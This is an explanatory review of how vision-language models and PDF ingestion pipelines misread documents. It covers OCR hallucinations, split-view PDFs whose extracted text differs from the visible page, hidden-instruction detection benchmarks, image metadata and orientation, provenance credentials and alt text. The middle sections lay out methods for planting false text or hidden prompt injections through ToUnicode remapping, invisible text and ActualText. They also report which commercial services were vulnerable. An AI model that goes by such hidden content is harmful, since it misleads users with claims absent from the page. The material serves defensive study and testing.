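In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) compared 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten reports on poor-quality microfilm. Researchers use such records to investigate human rights abuses, so a wrong name can matter more than many punctuation errors.

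Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose VLM, had the lowest median character error rate (CER), at 1.72% in its reasoning mode, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen failed badly on a few pages, which raised its mean CER to 11.17%, slightly above docTR's 10.23%. Someone using Qwen to process a whole archive would need to find those pages.

Gardella and colleagues checked the transcriptions by eye and found that VLMs corrected some spelling mistakes and left others. In lists of names, the models added people who were not on the page. They also replaced the names of people and countries with other names, usually where the original was perfectly legible. Models that accepted free-form instructions had been told to preserve the spelling and invent nothing.

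The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common they are. It also explains how a low word error rate can hide them. Replacing one surname in a 300-word report adds only 0.3 percentage points to the rate, but could place the wrong person at the scene of a crime.

### Text that nobody can read

Parts of the microfilm were so damaged that no text was recoverable. Gardella and colleagues instructed the models to mark such places as illegible, but most produced plausible words instead. Different models produced different words for the same damaged area, which suggests the words came from their language priors.

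FaithC4 contains only legible letters, so it does not test this problem. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does, using 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and other documents with blurred or covered characters. A model had to copy the clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. If a coffee stain covers the second digit of "22:40" on the timetable, the correct answer is "2 :40", even if the surrounding departures make 22:40 likely.

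GPT-4o scored 30 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35, while a 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained for the task scored 58. They present the difference as a reduction in invented text, but the scores also reflect other abilities. GPT-4o scored only 23 on the clear characters and 36 on the unclear ones, although it matched the trained model on an ordinary test of text in photographs. It may have had trouble with the required answer format, which He and colleagues' model had been trained on.

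### Finding mistakes instead of hiding them

A model that silently corrects the text on a sign can't warn the sign's owner about a spelling mistake. For *ReViCo*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,229 photographs of everyday Chinese and English text, some with mistakes. They tested whether models could detect if an image contained an error, identify the wrong words or characters, and correct them. In one example, a cardboard sign on a bicycle reads "SEAL" instead of "SALE", a mistake that a spellchecker would miss because "seal" is a real word.

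The table gives F1 scores, which here penalise both missed errors and false alarms.

| Model | Noticing that an image contains an error | Correcting every error in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.9 | 35.4 |

On a sample of 200 images, two people (one for each language) judged 94.5% correctly and fully corrected 82 of the 100 images with errors. The best model in that comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully corrected 57. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a large gap remains between models and people. However, the comparison did not include Seed-2.0 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test.

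Zhang and colleagues also gave some models a perfect transcription without the image. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL corrected individual words better with the transcription than with the image (23.6 against 19.0), while the 32-billion version did better with the image (32.7 against 27.3). The smaller model seems to have had more trouble reading, whereas the larger one could use the scene. The test somewhat favours images because the annotators chose errors that require visual clues to correct.

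### Adding OCR text to the image

Adding text from a separate OCR system to the prompt helped early VLMs. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Law for OCR* (2024) found that it made Qwen-VL-Chat more accurate on questions about photographs and documents. Later results are less consistent. *OCRBench v2* (2025), a broad test of reading and reasoning, found that text from PaddleOCR helped little.

*Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that giving models an accurate transcription along with the image raised their scores, especially for smaller models.

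In long documents, adding OCR text to page images may help mainly by showing the model where to look. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found but Not Read*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 2,346 questions about documents of 16 to 24 pages. They gave the model images of 16 pages, which almost always included those with the answer. Adding OCR passages that shared words with the question raised accuracy from 35.0% to 50.6% on questions that needed one page, and from 15.3% to 28.7% on those that needed two.

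They then tried different additions to the same page images.

| Addition | Gain on one-page questions, points | Gain on two-page questions, points |
|---|---|---|
| Selected OCR passages | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| Enlarged selection: all OCR text from the 16 pages | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| Image crops of the selected passages, without text | 15.2 | 12.3 |
| Red boxes around the passages on the pages | −3.0 | 0.5 |

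The crops helped almost as much as the text of the same passages, even though they contained no new information. The model could evidently read most of the evidence once it no longer had to find it among 16 crowded pages. The text's accuracy also mattered, since replacing the OCR output with the exact text stored in the PDF roughly doubled the gain.

On a separate set of documents, extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the answer was in ordinary text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the answer was in a chart or figure. A list of the numbers in a chart does not show which bar each one belongs to.

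*Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) tested systems on degraded images and found that word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) did not consistently predict how well the systems answered questions, because a model can sometimes work out the meaning despite recognition errors.

### When the OCR text is wrong

*FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that faulty OCR text can mislead a model. The researchers added OCR text to the prompts of two Qwen3-VL models, with an instruction to treat the image as the main source, and neither model improved. They think the models may have relied on duplicated fragments, broken symbols and lines in the wrong order, but they did not test this by correcting the text.

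Xia and colleagues added text from an unrelated document and found no detectable effect. This is reassuring about irrelevant text but is weak evidence about text that contradicts the image. A wrong departure time in an otherwise correct transcription is harder to ignore than a passage about another subject, because it looks like a plausible answer.

None of these studies changed just one fact in the OCR text while leaving the image intact. For the timetable, a researcher could pair an image showing 22:40 with OCR text giving 23:40 and ask the model when the last bus leaves. Repeating the question with the correct OCR text and with no OCR text would show whether the wrong time changed the answer or the model had misread the image.

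## Documents whose text layer differs from the page image

A PDF can show a last departure of 22:40 while software that extracts its text gets 23:40. In this case, the file stores the wrong time separately from the instructions that draw the right one, so the mismatch is not an OCR error.

### Two paths from one file

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. An instruction for text gives a position, a font and a series of character codes. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the corresponding shape. Fonts can assign codes differently, so code 82 may draw an R in one font and a bullet in another.

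To extract text, a program has to convert the same codes into Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Liu and Ming (2026) describe the steps in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. The program first looks for a ToUnicode table in the font, which lists the character or string that each code stands for. Without that table, it infers the characters from the names of the shapes in the font. If the names are missing too, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number. Programs handle missing information differently, so two of them can extract different text from one file.

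A passage can also have an attribute called ActualText, which replaces the text that the codes would give. A viewer ignores both ToUnicode and ActualText when it draws the page, and the PDF standard does not require the drawn text and the extracted text to match.

This separation has good uses, and PDF supported it long before anyone gave PDFs to language models. Without a ToUnicode table, text in a font with unusual codes could look right on screen but turn into gibberish when someone copies or searches for it. ActualText lets a screen reader pronounce "departure" as one word when a hyphen splits it across two lines.

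### Old text under a scanned page

A scanned page is a picture, so it has no text to extract until someone runs OCR on it. The OCR program usually adds its result as invisible text, aligned with the words in the picture so that people can search and select them. That text, including any errors, stays in the file even after better OCR programs become available.

Suppose the bus company scanned its timetable in 2008 and the OCR program misread 22:40 as 22:10. A passenger who opens the file today sees the right time, but a service that extracts the text layer gives its model the wrong one. If the service runs its own OCR only on pages without a text layer, it won't correct the mistake.

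An attacker can add invisible text the same way OCR programs do, so a filter that removes all invisible text would also remove the text layer from ordinary searchable scans.

### A two-column page with nothing hidden

Extracted text can also differ from the page in word order, even when every word is visible and correct. Each drawing instruction has its own coordinates, so a PDF can list the instructions in any order without changing how the page looks.

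One of Liu and Ming's test pages has six items in two columns, which a person reads row by row as A B C D E F. The file draws the whole left column before the right one, so software that follows the file's order extracts A C E B D F.

Suppose the timetable has a table like this one:

| Day | Last bus |
|---|---|
| Weekdays | 22:40 |
| Saturdays | 23:40 |
| Sundays | 21:40 |

Without the headings, the extracted text could be "Weekdays Saturdays Sundays 22:40 23:40 21:40". A model could give 22:40, the weekday time, as the Sunday time because it comes right after "Sundays". It might still match the days to the times in order. But if the Saturday cell were blank because no bus ran, the text would be "Weekdays Saturdays Sundays 22:40 21:40", with nothing to show which day had no bus.

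Software can avoid this error by sorting words by their position on the page. On a newspaper page, however, reading straight across can garble the text by joining lines from separate columns. Liu and Ming tested 16 programs and processing systems, and eight extracted the two-column page in the wrong order. A filter for hidden text would miss this error because no text is hidden, and so would a check that only compares which words appear.

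### Twenty-five gaps in four families

To find such mismatches systematically, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable description of the PDF format. They had a language model suggest where programs might interpret a file differently, then tested the suggestions with 532 groups of files. Open-source PDF programs disagreed about the page's appearance or its text in 154 groups, including 72 where they disagreed about the text. Many of these differences had the same cause, so Liu and Ming reduced them to 25 "extraction gaps", each a repeatable way to make the extracted text differ from a page that looks normal. They found no close counterpart for 14 of the 25 in earlier research on PDF attacks.

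| Family | Gaps | What a person sees | What software may extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared text overrides visible text | 3 | "22:40" | "23:40" |
| Extractable text that the page does not display | 11 | Nothing, because the text is transparent, covered, outside the page or too small | The full text |
| Changed reading order | 3 | Items arranged in rows | The same items in another order |
| Font-decoding differences | 8 | Normal letters | Other characters, because the font lacks information and programs guess |

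Some of these mismatches are accidental. For example, drawing a black box over a name in a PDF hides the name from readers but may leave the text underneath, where software can still extract it.

Ten of the 16 systems both display pages and extract text, and the other six supply text to other software. Every gap affected at least one system, and the number of gaps per system ranged from 9 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in PDFium, an open-source PDF library. A low count does not necessarily mean accurate extraction, because Liu and Ming counted a gap only when the wrong text came out. In several font tests, Acrobat failed to export the text at all.

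The systems also relied on different parts of the file. An altered ToUnicode table caused errors in 13 of the 16 systems, while ActualText caused errors in only five. All six systems that supply text to other software ignored ActualText, which prevented errors here but would also make them miss legitimate corrections.

### Seven commercial services

Liu and Ming then tested whether the wrong text appeared in the answers of seven commercial services, using the models available in March 2026. They uploaded one-page PDFs through each service's API and asked for either a short summary or the answer to a question. The altered text contained false claims or wrong answers but no instructions to the model. As a control, they ran unaltered versions of the documents 1,260 times, and the false claims and wrong answers never appeared.

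They made ten attempts with each combination of service, gap and task, and counted a combination as vulnerable if at least one attempt succeeded. This lenient criterion makes little difference to the results, because at least eight of the ten attempts succeeded in 161 of the 169 vulnerable combinations.

The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that affected each service.

| Model | Official API | Web chat | Other test |
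|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 through Amazon Bedrock |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 through Microsoft Azure |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | 21 in web chat with a 120-page file |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 | None |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long by API, Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 | None |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | None |

The models also differed in which kinds of gap affected them. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to every gap involving overridden or undisplayed text. Its only reading-order failure was the two-column page, whereas Qwen-Long failed all three reading-order tests. GLM-5.1 was vulnerable to all 11 kinds of undisplayed text but only one font-decoding gap. Gemini's API was vulnerable to the fewest gaps, 12, of which 10 involved undisplayed text. The paper is inconsistent about whether the other two included any font-decoding gaps.

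### Why the model's name predicted so little

A service's ingestion software, which converts an uploaded file into model input, affected the results more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, but all three had the same 15 gaps through Anthropic's API. GPT-5.4 had four fewer gaps through Azure than through OpenAI's own API. Azure blocked text outside the page, text of almost no size, text squashed to zero height, and the two-column reordering.

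GPT-5.5 had 18 gaps through OpenAI's API, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three that disappeared were among the four that Azure had blocked with GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming attribute this to a change in how OpenAI processes files. The answers alone don't rule out that GPT-5.5 received the hidden text and ignored it, but Azure's blocking of the same text makes their explanation more likely.

The most direct evidence comes from Ollama and LM Studio, two applications that run models on a user's own computer. Liu and Ming could inspect the text that these applications passed to the model, and found the wrong text in 16 of the 25 cases with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio. These counts do not depend on the model. With the commercial services, they could see only the answers, so they had to infer what the ingestion software had done.

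They also made a four-page PDF that distinguishes all 16 processing systems by the text each one extracts from it. A developer could use such a file to learn how a service reads PDFs, but not to identify the exact software version. The information a service displays about its own processing may be unreliable. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed a log naming the PyPDF2 library, but its answer did not match that library's output.

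### What providers send to the model

If a model receives only the extracted text, even a very capable one cannot know that the page shows 22:40. If it also receives the page image, it can notice the conflict. The APIs of the three largest American providers normally send both:

- Anthropic's *PDF support* describes converting each page into an image and sending it to Claude along with the page's extracted text.
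- According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's main API for developers, the Responses API, does the same for models that accept images.
- Google's *Document understanding* describes the same combination for Gemini 3 models and adds that customers pay nothing for the extracted text.

Amazon Bedrock's Converse interface gives Claude only a document's extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. Liu and Ming do not say whether they used this text-only mode on Bedrock, so their result there does not show whether adding the page image helps.

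OpenAI lets developers save money by sending the model page images in low detail, but the setting does not change the extracted text the model receives. Low detail is the default for models before GPT-5.6, and high detail is the default for GPT-5.6 and later models. Liu and Ming's tests used default settings, so if low detail was already the default in March 2026, GPT-5.4 may have had trouble checking the text against the page. They did not test GPT-5.6 or later models.

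For Word files and most other document types, OpenAI and Google extract only text, so the model has no page image to compare it with.

None of the three providers' guides explains what the model does when image and text disagree. Liu and Ming found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 repeated claims that appeared only in the extracted text. Both models had also received the page images, if the services worked as documented.

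A model may treat an extra paragraph in the text layer as a passage it missed in the image, not as a contradiction. Overridden text is a clearer test because the text layer replaces a claim shown on the page with a different one. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to all three gaps of this kind. Liu and Ming did not vary the page image or ask the model about differences, so their experiment cannot show whether it detected the conflict and used the text anyway or never compared the two.

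### Filters and a file scanner

OpenDataLoader, a program that prepares PDFs for language models, has built-in filters against hidden instructions. In Liu and Ming's tests, it removed text of almost no size, text of zero height and text in switched-off layers, but still extracted the other eight kinds of undisplayed text. It was also vulnerable to an altered ToUnicode table and to two of the three reading-order gaps.

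Kimi's service seemed to drop whole hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible code. Those characters may do more harm than an extra paragraph, because a user who asks for a reference number gets a plausible but wrong one.

Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that searches a file for structures that can make the displayed page differ from the extracted text. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per document on average, while rendering the pages and running Tesseract on them takes more than 20. The scanner flagged all 25 of their test files, as expected, because they wrote its rules for those gaps.

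To measure false alarms, they ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers.

| Family | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Undisplayed text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The high rate in the last row comes mainly from TeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists, which often embeds fonts without a ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these font warnings by hand and found no attacks, but with a sample that small, up to about 10% of such warnings could still be attacks. Liu and Ming recommend comparing the displayed and extracted text of flagged files instead of blocking the files automatically.

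### CrackedPDFs

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested whether software can detect hidden instructions in a PDF before they reach a model. Many filters inspect only the extracted text, which doesn't record where the words were on the page or whether they were visible.

The benchmark has 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents. A third of the files contain a hidden instruction. The rest are harmless and include "matched confounders", which are altered versions of the same base documents. These make it harder for a detector to score well just by recognising traces of the software that generated the files.

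The table gives F1 scores for five detectors on 2,919 files kept out of training.

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection filter | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

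Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not count the perfect score as a success, because the word-frequency model relied on markers that their generator had placed around the instructions. They removed these markers from the text they gave the hybrid detector.

The paper concludes that a detector should examine the document's structure as well as its text. The hybrid's score is consistent with this but doesn't show how much the structure helped, because the paper reports no results for a detector trained on the cleaned text alone. PromptGuard found only about 25% of the instructions, but unlike the hybrid, it wasn't trained on these documents. A detector that used only structure performed poorly.

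The hybrid detector missed 2 of the 973 files with injected instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. In a separate comparison of the injected files with their 973 matched confounders, it classified 95.9% correctly, making about 80 errors. If these were the same 2 misses and 78 false alarms, it flagged 8% of the confounders and none of the other harmless files. Its false alarm rate in practice would then depend on how many ordinary PDFs resemble the confounders.

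The detector also had trouble with instructions hidden in acrostics, an attack type left out of its training. It scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

All the documents are artificial and one page long, and the attacks add text without remapping visible characters or reordering existing text. The benchmark excludes scans, and Liu and Ming's test files have no faulty OCR layers, so neither study measures how often an old OCR error like the 22:10 departure misleads a model.

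### Reading only the rendered page

A service can avoid the text layer by rendering each page as an image and giving the model only those images. The model then cannot receive overridden text, undisplayed text, text in a misleading file order or an old OCR layer. Liu and Ming call this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the service applies it consistently.

It does not protect against instructions that are visible on the page, or against near-white letters that a person overlooks.

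A service that discards the text layer also loses an exact copy of the words in most PDFs created on a computer. The model then has to read the words from the page image, and it may miss small print when the image is shrunk or silently correct a misspelling. In a collection of trustworthy digital documents, these errors could outnumber the mismatches that discarding the text layer prevents.

Page images also use more tokens. Anthropic estimates that on Bedrock, a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text and images. That is about 2,000 tokens per page for the images, so those of a 120-page document would need about 240,000, more than the 200,000-token context window of some Claude models.

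Gemini's web chat handled long files differently from short ones, possibly because of cost. Liu and Ming added harmless pages before each test page. None of the 25 gaps worked in files of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that the model was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 gaps worked, including all those involving overridden or undisplayed text. Gemini gave the user no sign that anything had changed.

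Liu and Ming inferred Gemini's switch to extracted text from its answers, and the threshold could be anywhere between 80 and 120 pages. They always put the altered page last, so the test cannot show whether Gemini used extracted text for the whole file or only for the pages after a certain point.

Anthropic's Claude app makes a similar switch. According to one version of its help page, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. According to another version, Claude switches to text only above 1,000 pages, so the threshold may have changed.

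Testing a service with a short PDF therefore gives little evidence of how it handles a long one. Gemini's web chat would probably have used the page images if a 120-page file had been split in half, since the 80-page files caused no errors. But a user would have to know about the limit to think of this.

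## Metadata stored in the image file

The metadata in an image file can contradict the picture. VLMs usually don't receive metadata as text, but the orientation tag can determine whether the model gets the picture upright or sideways.

### One file, several dates and captions

Cameras write EXIF fields. According to *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), these can include the camera's make and model, exposure settings, GPS coordinates, capture time and the software that processed the picture. IPTC and XMP fields often hold information that people or programs add later, such as captions and copyright notices.

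The three formats overlap, and Transloadit's *What is Image Metadata?* warns that editing only one copy of a date or caption can leave conflicting values. Suppose the bus company captions a photo "Route 12 stop", and an employee later corrects the XMP caption to "Route 21 stop" but leaves the IPTC caption unchanged. Two programs can then show different captions for the same file.

A sample file in the documentation of PhotoPrism, a photo-management program, has a subtler conflict between its times and its coordinates. Its capture time is 17:48 and its GPS time is 15:48 UTC, a two-hour difference that fits central Europe in October, but its coordinates are in Anaheim, California, where the local time would have been 08:48. Someone may have replaced the coordinates before publishing the example, or the camera's clock may have been set to European time. A program that used only some of these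 fields could describe a morning in California or an evening in Europe.

### Whether models receive metadata

Anthropic states that Claude does not parse or receive any metadata from images. The statement doesn't mention file names separately. OpenAI tells developers that its models don't process original file names or metadata, and its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* repeats this for ChatGPT. Google's *Image understanding*, the guide to image inputs for Gemini, covers neither metadata nor file names.

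According to OpenAI, last year's file name on the timetable would not mislead its models by itself, but the companies' statements don't cover text that an application adds. A photo-library app might copy each picture's date and place into the prompt so its assistant can answer questions about a holiday. Any wrong date in the metadata would then reach the model as ordinary text.

An agent can also open the file with a tool. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes an informal test by Sam Patterson, a skilled player of Geoguessr, a game about guessing where photos were taken. Patterson put false GPS coordinates in the files and reminded OpenAI's o3 model to read them with Python. In the example Willison quotes, o3 rejected the coordinates because they were in suburban Bangkok, while the scene looked like a coffee-growing area in the Andes.

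This shows that metadata can reach a model through a tool, but it is weak evidence that models resist false metadata, because the two places looked very different. Coordinates for another town in the same region would have been harder to reject. A caption field can also contain an instruction, so an agent that opens the file could encounter a prompt injection that isn't visible in the picture.

No published study seems to change only an image's EXIF date, embedded caption or file name and measure the effect on a VLM's answers. The closest is *GeoContext* (2026), which gives models location hints and claims in the prompt. It reports that models rely on hints to a similar degree whether or not the hints are trustworthy, and that they confirm false claims about where a photo was taken. An application that copies GPS fields into a prompt could cause similar errors, but the study did not test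 metadata in files.

### The tag that turns the picture

When someone holds a phone upright, the camera may still store the photo as a landscape grid of pixels. It then writes an orientation tag with a value from 1 to 8, covering the four quarter-turn positions and their mirror images. A value of 1 means no change, and 6 means the viewing software should turn the picture 90° clockwise. A program that ignores the tag passes the photo on sideways.

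Research software, like careless applications, sometimes ignores orientation tags. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that 28 of the 100 photos in its pilot experiments had a tag indicating that the image should be rotated or flipped, which the loading code had ignored. The researchers had to correct the code in 13 places and reprocess the affected photos.

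*Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photos and found that four ignored the orientation tag. These are not VLMs, but they load the same kinds of files. On one set of scenes, turning the sideways photos upright raised Depth Anything 3's accuracy in estimating camera positions from 0.48 to 0.75 but lowered π³'s from 0.80 to 0.66.

Applying the orientation tag doesn't always help, because the tag can be wrong. *Which Way Is Up?* found 34 sideways photos in one collection whose tags marked them as upright. Another collection had a photo that was stored upright but had a tag that would turn it sideways. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) measured the cloudiness of water with phone cameras. The tags on all its Huawei images had the value 0, which the standard does not define.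 Rotating these images to match the training photos reduced the average error by about 7%.

*Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) describes how such errors arise. Some editing programs delete the orientation tag when they save a file, and others rotate the pixels without updating the tag, so the next image viewer rotates them again. The phone's orientation sensor is also unreliable when the camera points at the ground, so a photo of a printed timetable lying on a table could get a wrong tag even if all the software works properly.

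Anthropic and Google advise users to check that images are correctly oriented, but neither they nor OpenAI explain whether their services apply the orientation tag before discarding the metadata. A developer can test this by storing an image with red on the left half and blue on the right, then setting the tag to 6. The model receives red above blue if the service applies the tag, and red on the left if the service ignores it.

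### Models often can't tell which way a picture has turned

A model that receives a photo sideways might detect the rotation and compensate for it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify an image's rotation. They turned each photo counterclockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and offered those four angles as answers, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on a set of 50 photos.

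| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The human scores come from three evaluators, and the researchers discarded photos that two or more evaluators got wrong. This inflates the human scores, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

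GPT-5 averages exactly 50% across the 90° and 270° columns, the score expected from a model that recognised every sideways photo but guessed the direction. GPT-4o's higher score at 90° seems to come mostly from a bias toward one direction. When Niu and colleagues asked it only for the direction of a quarter turn, it answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of 300 counterclockwise photos and 259 of 300 clockwise ones. GPT-5 did better on this simpler task, so confusion about direction can't fully explain its errors.

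Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photos, but this did not solve the problem. Accuracy on upside-down images rose to about 80%. On sideways images, whenever accuracy rose at 90°, it fell at 270°, and vice versa.

A voting method worked better. The researchers rotated each photo by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked GPT-4o how far each version was rotated, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took the most common result. One version is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises both. It tends to answer "90°" for both sideways versions, which is correct for one of them, so three of the four votes can be right. Voting gave 80% to 88% accuracy at every angle, but each photo needed four calls to the model.

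These models are all more than a year old, but OpenAI's warning about rotated images also applies to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives a similar warning for Claude.

A model might read a sideways timetable correctly without being able to name the angle of rotation. Two studies tested related skills. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open VLMs detected that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases. In two tests of how far it had turned, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%, where guessing would give 33.3%. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked models what the writing in an image would read after a half turn. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right at most 1.75% of the time on each of five versions of the question. Neither task is the same as answering questions about a sideways photo.

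An application can correct a document page's rotation before passing it to the model. *Seeing Straight* (2025) uses a separate classifier to detect the rotation from the pixels, then turns the page upright before OCR. This avoids relying on the orientation tag, which is least dependable for documents photographed from above.

### Camera traces that survive deletion

Deleting the metadata still leaves traces of the camera in the pixels, because lenses, exposure settings and JPEG compression slightly change them. Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens (2023), in *EXIF as Language*, trained a model to match small patches of photos with the EXIF fields from the same files. Even when a file had no metadata, the model could find signs that someone had combined two photos, because patches from different cameras didn't match.

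In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why vision encoders pick up such traces without being trained to. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict how an image had been taken or processed. The classifiers did much better than chance, so the encoders' outputs must contain this information.

They attribute this to a correlation between camera settings and subjects in the training data. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. An encoder can therefore use signs of a long lens as a clue to the caption, and training reinforces this.

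Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned a setting to each type of object and varied how often images of that object used it. When the setting was unrelated to the object, the trained encoder's output contained almost no information about JPEG compression. As the link became stronger, the output contained more information about compression and also about the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers had not changed.

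This is good evidence that such correlations can cause the effect, because the researchers controlled the correlation directly. However, the natural correlation between JPEG settings and objects is much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet set and 0.067 in a larger one, while the artificial correlations went up to about 1. Encoders trained on the larger set were more sensitive to these traces, as expected if the correlation causes the effect, but their training also differed slightly in other ways.

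Stojnić and colleagues got similar but less complete results when they trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, in which camera settings correlated with captions to different degrees. The strongest correlation made object recognition depend more on the type of camera, but the results on predicting the settings themselves were less conclusive.

Randomly blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training considerably reduced this sensitivity. For encoders that were already trained, an added layer trained to hide JPEG settings also hid other traces. But the sensitivity is also useful, as it may partly explain why the output of encoders such as CLIP helps detect AI-generated images.

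The study covers encoders of the kinds used in VLMs, but not the answers of complete VLMs, so it doesn't show how often a different camera or compression setting would change an answer. The traces it measured reflect how a photo was taken and processed, so no one can recover a deleted caption or exact GPS coordinates from them.

### Signed records of an image's history

Anyone can edit an EXIF date, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records called content credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main unit, a manifest, as a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Some cameras, editing programs and image generators add a manifest automatically.

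The signature also covers a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. If someone changes a protected byte, the hash no longer matches, so a checking program can detect the change. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls this a hard binding. A soft binding uses a watermark or a code based on the picture's appearance to link the picture to its record.

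Missing credentials prove very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes remove them, and most images never had any. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record would be suspicious only if all images, real and synthetic, normally carried one. A watermark can help after a screenshot. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), it holds less information than a manifest but may survive long enough to lead a checker to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

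A valid signature shows that the signed statements have not changed since someone signed them, but not that they are true or complete. A camera could correctly sign a photo of a printed fake, and the record would still be accurate about the camera and the time. A manifest can also claim that a person made an AI-generated image and still have a valid signature, as long as the signer's key is valid. If the same image contains a watermark from an AI generator, the two records contradict each other even though each passes its own check.

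The hash may not cover the whole file either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the standard allows an "exclusion range", a part of the file where changes do not count as tampering. It argues that checkers should detect changes to any part of the file, including metadata outside the C2PA record. Until they do, a false EXIF date in that range could appear beside valid credentials.

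*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists verdicts for combinations of manifests, watermarks and registry records. In several cases where the file doesn't match its manifest's hash, the verdict is "indeterminate", even if a watermark is detectable. This is cautious, since a mismatch could come from a forged record or harmless recompression.

Content credentials are metadata, so Claude and OpenAI's models don't receive them with an uploaded image. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot tell from the picture whether it is AI-generated. An application that needs this information has to check the credentials in the original file before resizing it or deleting its metadata, then give the model the result as text.

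## Alt text and the page around the image

Models seldom receive an image file's metadata, but browsing agents often receive the alt text that a web page attaches to the image. That text may differ from the picture for a good reason or by mistake.

### What alt text should contain

The right alt text depends on the picture's purpose on the page. "Home" suits a bus company's logo when it links to the home page, but on a page about the logo's history, the alt text would need to describe the bus in the logo. A decorative image, such as a wavy line between two paragraphs, should have empty alt text, which tells screen readers to skip it.

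Software cannot tell from empty alt text alone whether an image is decorative. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks websites against accessibility guidelines. On a saved copy of the OpenStax home page, the agent judged some images with empty alt text to be informative and others to be decorative. The evaluation counted this as a correct detection because an existing report also listed a problem with the page's images, but it did not require the problem to involve the same images.

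Alt text can be faulty for several reasons. An employee may replace a picture and leave the old text, or copy the text from another product. A program may write the description and get a detail wrong. A seller may fill it with search terms, or with a claim meant for shopping agents. The alt attribute doesn't record who wrote the text or when, so these cases can look identical in the code.

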